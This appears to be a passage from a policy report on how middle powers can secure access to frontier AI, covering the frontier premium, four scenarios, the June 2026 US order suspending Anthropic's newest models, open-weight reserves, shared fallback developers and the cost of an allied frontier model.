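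Leicht also co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so his advice to buy American suits a programme he already favours. Caffarra, a European critic of dependence on American technology, rejects the underlying premise that frontier models are "core to all value" and warns that tying European industry to American labs will lead to further capture. On that view, Mistral needs to sell good enough models to customers who want control over them rather than catch up, and Large 4 is a respectable attempt on a small computing budget.

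The frontier's continued advance is also less of a problem for followers than Leicht suggests. It prevents a country from overtaking the leaders, but a follower can stay the same distance behind for years, as Chinese developers of open-weight models have done on much smaller budgets. Leicht himself would keep a developer like Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies. His warning about protecting a national developer from competition still applies, and the obvious remedy is to let ministries and firms choose their own models and make the developer compete for their contracts.

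In June 2026, after the US government restricted a leading American model, Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that sceptics like himself had dismissed sovereign frontier AI "too readily". But he estimated that a serious attempt would cost a coalition of countries about $500 billion over four years, and he called national champions such as Mistral and Cohere "an insufficient model" for it.

### How close to the front is close enough

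RUSI's contributors think that a model "near the front of the pack" is enough for the overwhelming majority of uses. Leicht disagrees, because he expects firms with weaker AI to lose business to better-equipped rivals, and governments to struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges. He also expects attackers to have nearly the best systems, so defenders will need them too. Both sides favour adoption, but RUSI's version could run largely on open-weight models, while Leicht's requires frontier models from abroad. According to Stanford FSI, national plans often leave open which uses can rely on "good enough" AI.

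Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best AI systems and open or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". People usually measure it in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind, so the premium is larger for a government that won't use Chinese models. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

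A three-month lag means that a ministry running the best open-weight model in December has roughly what the leaders were selling in September. Few hospitals or tax offices can reorganise their work in three months, so the model is not what holds most of them back. RUSI is probably right about these users. The lag matters more to a bank under attack from someone whose tools are six months ahead of its own, or to a software company whose competitors rent the best coding agents.

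Months are an imperfect unit, though, because they measure how long a country must wait for a given ability but not how much it loses by waiting, which depends on how much models improve in the meantime. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model that does well on tests but badly on long, messy tasks, which would make the true premium larger than three months.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

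In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy describe four possible worlds, which differ in the size of the premium and the speed of progress at the frontier.

| | Slower progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Small premium** | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |
| **Large premium** | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |

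In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy. The gains come from huge amounts of computing, and the labs find ways to block distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's output. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts foreign access to the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some middle powers is then to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. An adoption programme is worth much less in this scenario because the best models may not be for sale. Safety work might be worth more if it persuaded American agencies that a country could be trusted with restricted systems.

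In the Tiered Access world, where progress is slower and the premium on frontier models is large, governments have time to negotiate. A middle power could seek frontier models for the few uses that need them, such as cyber defence and drug research, and run everything else on cheaper ones. It would need good testers to determine which uses need a frontier model.

If progress is fast and the premium is small, nearly everyone can get nearly the best AI, and countries compete on how quickly they can change. In this "Transform or Die" world, a national model would be out of date within months, and customers could download an equivalent for free. Governments would do more good by spending the money on reorganising public services and supporting people who lose their jobs.

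Adopt for Advantage is the scenario closest to the history Ding describes, with slower progress and cheap models that are only slightly behind the best. Training large numbers of ordinary engineers would bring benefits over many years. Specialised models would also keep their value longest in this scenario, because general models would take longer to overtake them.

The three authors warn that the two variables are linked, because heavy spending on computing may produce both faster progress and a larger lead, and that the world may move from one scenario to another. At the end of 2026 progress is fast, and the premium is small for general work but larger in cybersecurity. A middle power's tax offices and hospitals are therefore probably in something like Transform or Die, while its cyber defenders are closer to Chokepoint World. A ministry can plan for both, with open-weight models and retraining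 for most of the public sector and a separate, more expensive arrangement for the agencies that need the best models.

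## Dependence on foreign AI and the ways to reduce it

The case for adoption depends on adopters having reliable access to models. A factory that bought a foreign lathe in 1900 could keep using it whatever the supplier or its government did next, but a hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so a customer who loses access can no longer use it.

Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* treats dependence on foreign AI as no different in kind from Europe's reliance on American software. Europeans benefited from Gmail and Google Maps even though Google made the money. Similarly, Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports. This is a good argument against shutting out foreign AI, but it is less reassuring about keeping access to it. South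 Korea and Taiwan also backed their own producers, and Washington never cut off its allies' access to Gmail, so their reliance on it was never tested.

### Three levels of risk

Leicht divides an importer's risks into three levels. At the lowest, the supplier behaves like an ordinary software vendor and raises prices or stops offering the full-strength model. At the second, it rations supply. Leicht compares this to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, because every query uses computing power that the supplier could use for its own training runs or for customers at home, and because nobody can stockpile AI. At the third, the supplier or its government cuts the customer off.

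Ways to reduce dependence on foreign AI differ greatly in cost. A ministry that worries about prices needs a second supplier rather than a national model. But a second supplier helps little if both suppliers are American and the US government stops exports.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually narrow a country's choices in industry, defence and culture while its formal sovereignty stays intact. A supplier with that much influence may never need to cut off access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

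### The cut-off of June 2026

Shortly before the cut-off, Anthropic was giving allies more access. Its Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to protect widely used software. Anthropic chose new partners whose software, if breached, could in most cases affect more than 100 million people. According to The Free Press Journal, the expansion added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

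On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to end all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor because the technique had exposed only simple, known flaws that other public models could also find. It complied anyway, and because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, it shut both models off for everyone, including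 Americans.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to Fortune (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski add that only approved American institutions and certain trusted partners could use it. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

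The episode shows that the third level of risk is real. The US government cut off its closest allies within hours, without published criteria, and most customers had no remedy under their contracts. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access. The episode is weaker evidence that Washington will use AI to coerce allies. Leicht thinks that American officials barely considered the effect abroad, though ministries in countries such as Canada and South Korea would find that hardly more reassuring than coercion.

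The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. Most customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, for less than three weeks. A bank whose software called Fable directly would still have had to switch models at short notice.

The quick reversal shows that the government was open to pressure, but it probably helped that Americans had lost access too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks on users. If developers install such checks, the next order could spare American customers and would then be easier to keep in place. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect the government to use this power again. They cite a June executive order that set up government review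 of frontier models before release, and reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

### Contracts and guarantees

Contracts are most useful as protection against price rises. Leicht recommends that importers avoid data-centre deals that tie them to one developer, and that they own the software connecting a model to their other systems so that they can change models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model in reserve and practise switching to it. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs the country's national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

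No contract with Anthropic could have overridden the Commerce Department, so protection against a cut-off has to come from an agreement between governments. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a right to remedies. The closest existing example of such an agreement that Leicht gives is the technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which has stalled.

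Chatham House presents full alignment with one superpower as the most coherent course for many middle powers, partly because it is supposed to guarantee access. The events of June 2026 weaken the case for this strategy, because the first order did not exempt even Britain and Japan, two of Washington's closest allies. An aligned country also gives up the competing supplier that would have kept prices down.

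Brookings would rather create more suppliers. It proposes that middle powers sign binding agreements to buy from one another, which would give their AI companies steady customers and revenue to borrow against. The agreements would keep alternative suppliers in business, but ministries would have to accept somewhat worse products where companies outside these countries lead.

### Computing at home

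Domestic computing capacity mainly protects against rationing. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which any middle power can afford. They distinguish this "inference sovereignty" from the ability to train frontier models, which they consider out of reach for nearly every state.

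Supplying a whole economy costs much more, and delays add to the cost. In a financial model published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. The time needed to get power matters more in the model than energy prices or tax incentives. A government that wants more domestic computing should therefore probably speed up permits and grid connections before it offers subsidies.

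Domestic computing capacity does not protect a country from losing access to a model it only rents. Britain's public AI computing grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of processing speed) within a year of its January 2025 AI plan, but British users still lost access to Fable along with everyone else. About 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects also have a foreign partner, usually an American one, according to a Center for a New American Security finding cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A country can keep using the chips it has installed, though, if it has its own model to run on them.

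### Open weights

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against being cut off from foreign AI, if a government has stored the weights and has enough computing power to run them. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running that model on 64 or more AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, which implies about $2 million to $3 million for 64 chips. One installation of that size could serve a security agency, but a whole civil service would need many.

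The stored copy goes out of date, however, and either superpower could prevent a newer one from replacing it. China could stop its companies from releasing their best models, and the United States could restrict Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering such restrictions, an association representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to defend the models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a similar statement two days later. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should keep their own copies rather than rely on a website or hosting service.

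Security agencies also need to know how far the reserve model trails the one they might lose. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. It never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81 per cent on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training data.

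### A shared fallback developer

A government that does not want to depend on Chinese releases could help keep a sub-frontier developer in business, as Leicht suggests European allies might do with Mistral. An order to Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect this supplier, which could continue to update its models. Mistral still needs American chips to train new models, so the protection would weaken if a dispute lasted for years.

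After the June cut-off, Leicht became more sceptical. He argued that a developer that trails the best models would not help if Washington restricts access to them and they determine the outcome of economic and military contests, and that importing is cheaper if access stays open. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, disagrees and warns that Europe will get "leftovers" if it gives up frontier AI. The head of the German translation company DeepL also wants European models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. Both men have a commercial interest in the question because their companies sell AI models.

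Leicht's dilemma does not cover sudden, partial and short cut-offs like the one that happened. A hospital or tax office that lost its main model for three weeks would benefit from a slightly worse one. The fallback is worth having for such cases if it stays cheap. Several countries could share the cost, and Leicht himself supports encouraging such developers through ordinary economic policy.

### Bargaining power

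Some countries might prevent a cut-off by ensuring that it would also hurt the supplier. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) identifies several European chokepoints that could deter American and Chinese pressure. The most famous is ASML's monopoly on chip-printing machines.

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj points out that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no influence in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure. The United States could retaliate through trade, finance or security, where the Dutch had much more to lose. He proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints, including ASML, Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment and Canadian energy, and bargain jointly for access to frontier models. Washington could still try to split the coalition by offering one member a private deal. But a failed coalition would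 cost far less than a failed frontier model, and a successful one could try to build a model later.

Leicht also wants to use European industry as bargaining power. In his essay *Alliance Engine*, which Caffarra quotes and attacks at length, he proposes that American labs supply the models while Europe contributes factories, industrial data and expertise. Governments would subsidise joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Each side would then need the other too much to break the agreement.

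Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, replies that the bargain would change once the factories had committed to a lab's model. Profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having an alternative. A manufacturer that has built its production around one lab's model no longer has an alternative, and no contract can cover everything that will happen over the following decades. The model would also have taken in the company's processes, trade secrets, prices and margins. Caffarra compares this with app stores. Developers expected fair terms because a store needs apps, but they had little bargaining power because there were two stores and 2 million apps.

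The dispute depends largely on how hard it is to change models. A manufacturer can threaten to leave if it keeps control of its data, its tests and the software that connects the model to its machines, but not if it lets the lab build all of these. Caffarra herself notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American ones, so European companies have an alternative when they sign a contract. They should use it to insist on keeping control of their data, tests and connecting software. Her warning about capture is most convincing for firms that integrate first and think about switching later.

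In June, Leicht himself described a further problem with his plan. "No interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration," he wrote of the US government. If so, joint ventures might deter a lab from raising its prices, but they would not stop another order from the Commerce Department.

### An allied frontier model

The remaining remedy is for allies to build a frontier model together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposed a multinational partnership seven months before the cut-off. By its figures, the United States had almost fourteen times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined, so no other member could catch up alone.

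Leicht's rough price of $500 billion over four years covers seven items.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Spending to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Temporary computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing developers | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
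| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. The largest item pays for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, nearly 800 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Leicht warns that his hardware figures could be far off and trusts only their order of magnitude.

Spread evenly, the project would cost $125 billion a year. That is about 0.36 per cent of the combined GDP of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, which is roughly $35 trillion. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Without those three, the cost would rise to about 0.5 per cent of the remaining members' GDP.

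He told Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price. A year's delay, half of which has already passed, would therefore raise it to $700 billion, or $175 billion a year. That is 0.5 per cent of the larger group's GDP and 0.7 per cent of the smaller group's.

These are large sums, but rich countries have found comparable amounts in emergencies. Leicht considers the project the only full hedge against losing access, because each cheaper option depends on something turning out well. Importing AI depends on American restraint, and using open weights depends on the developers behind the frontier staying close to it. He still expects governments to refuse, partly because the project has no clear buyers. Governments would be borrowing to fund a product that competes with those of established American companies, and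 Leicht thinks the coalition might have to push its own firms towards the new model. He also expects the developer to need subsidies after the four years his budget covers.

The project would still depend on the United States during its development. Nvidia might be willing to sell the chips, but the US government could block the sale. The allies' engineers would also need American coding agents until they had built their own, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. Leicht proposes threatening American access to ASML's machines and other supplies as a defence, but this would use up leverage that might otherwise have secured a cheaper import deal. Even if all goes well, he expects a frontier model about two years after the start, and the members would need other ways to reduce their dependence until then.

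In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a Blackwell chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 3 million of them could in principle perform 10^26 operations in about nine hours, while Mistral's 3,800 would need ten months.

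Leicht assigns most of the chips to experiments and to coding agents working inside the project, rather than to training a single model. Kaplan likewise calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A coalition that already knew Anthropic's methods could match one of its models with a small fraction of the hardware. The allies do not know those methods, so they would have to hire people who do or rediscover them through experiments. Leicht's estimate is probably more than they need to reach the frontier once, but it may not be enough to stay there, because American developers will keep adding to their own research computing.
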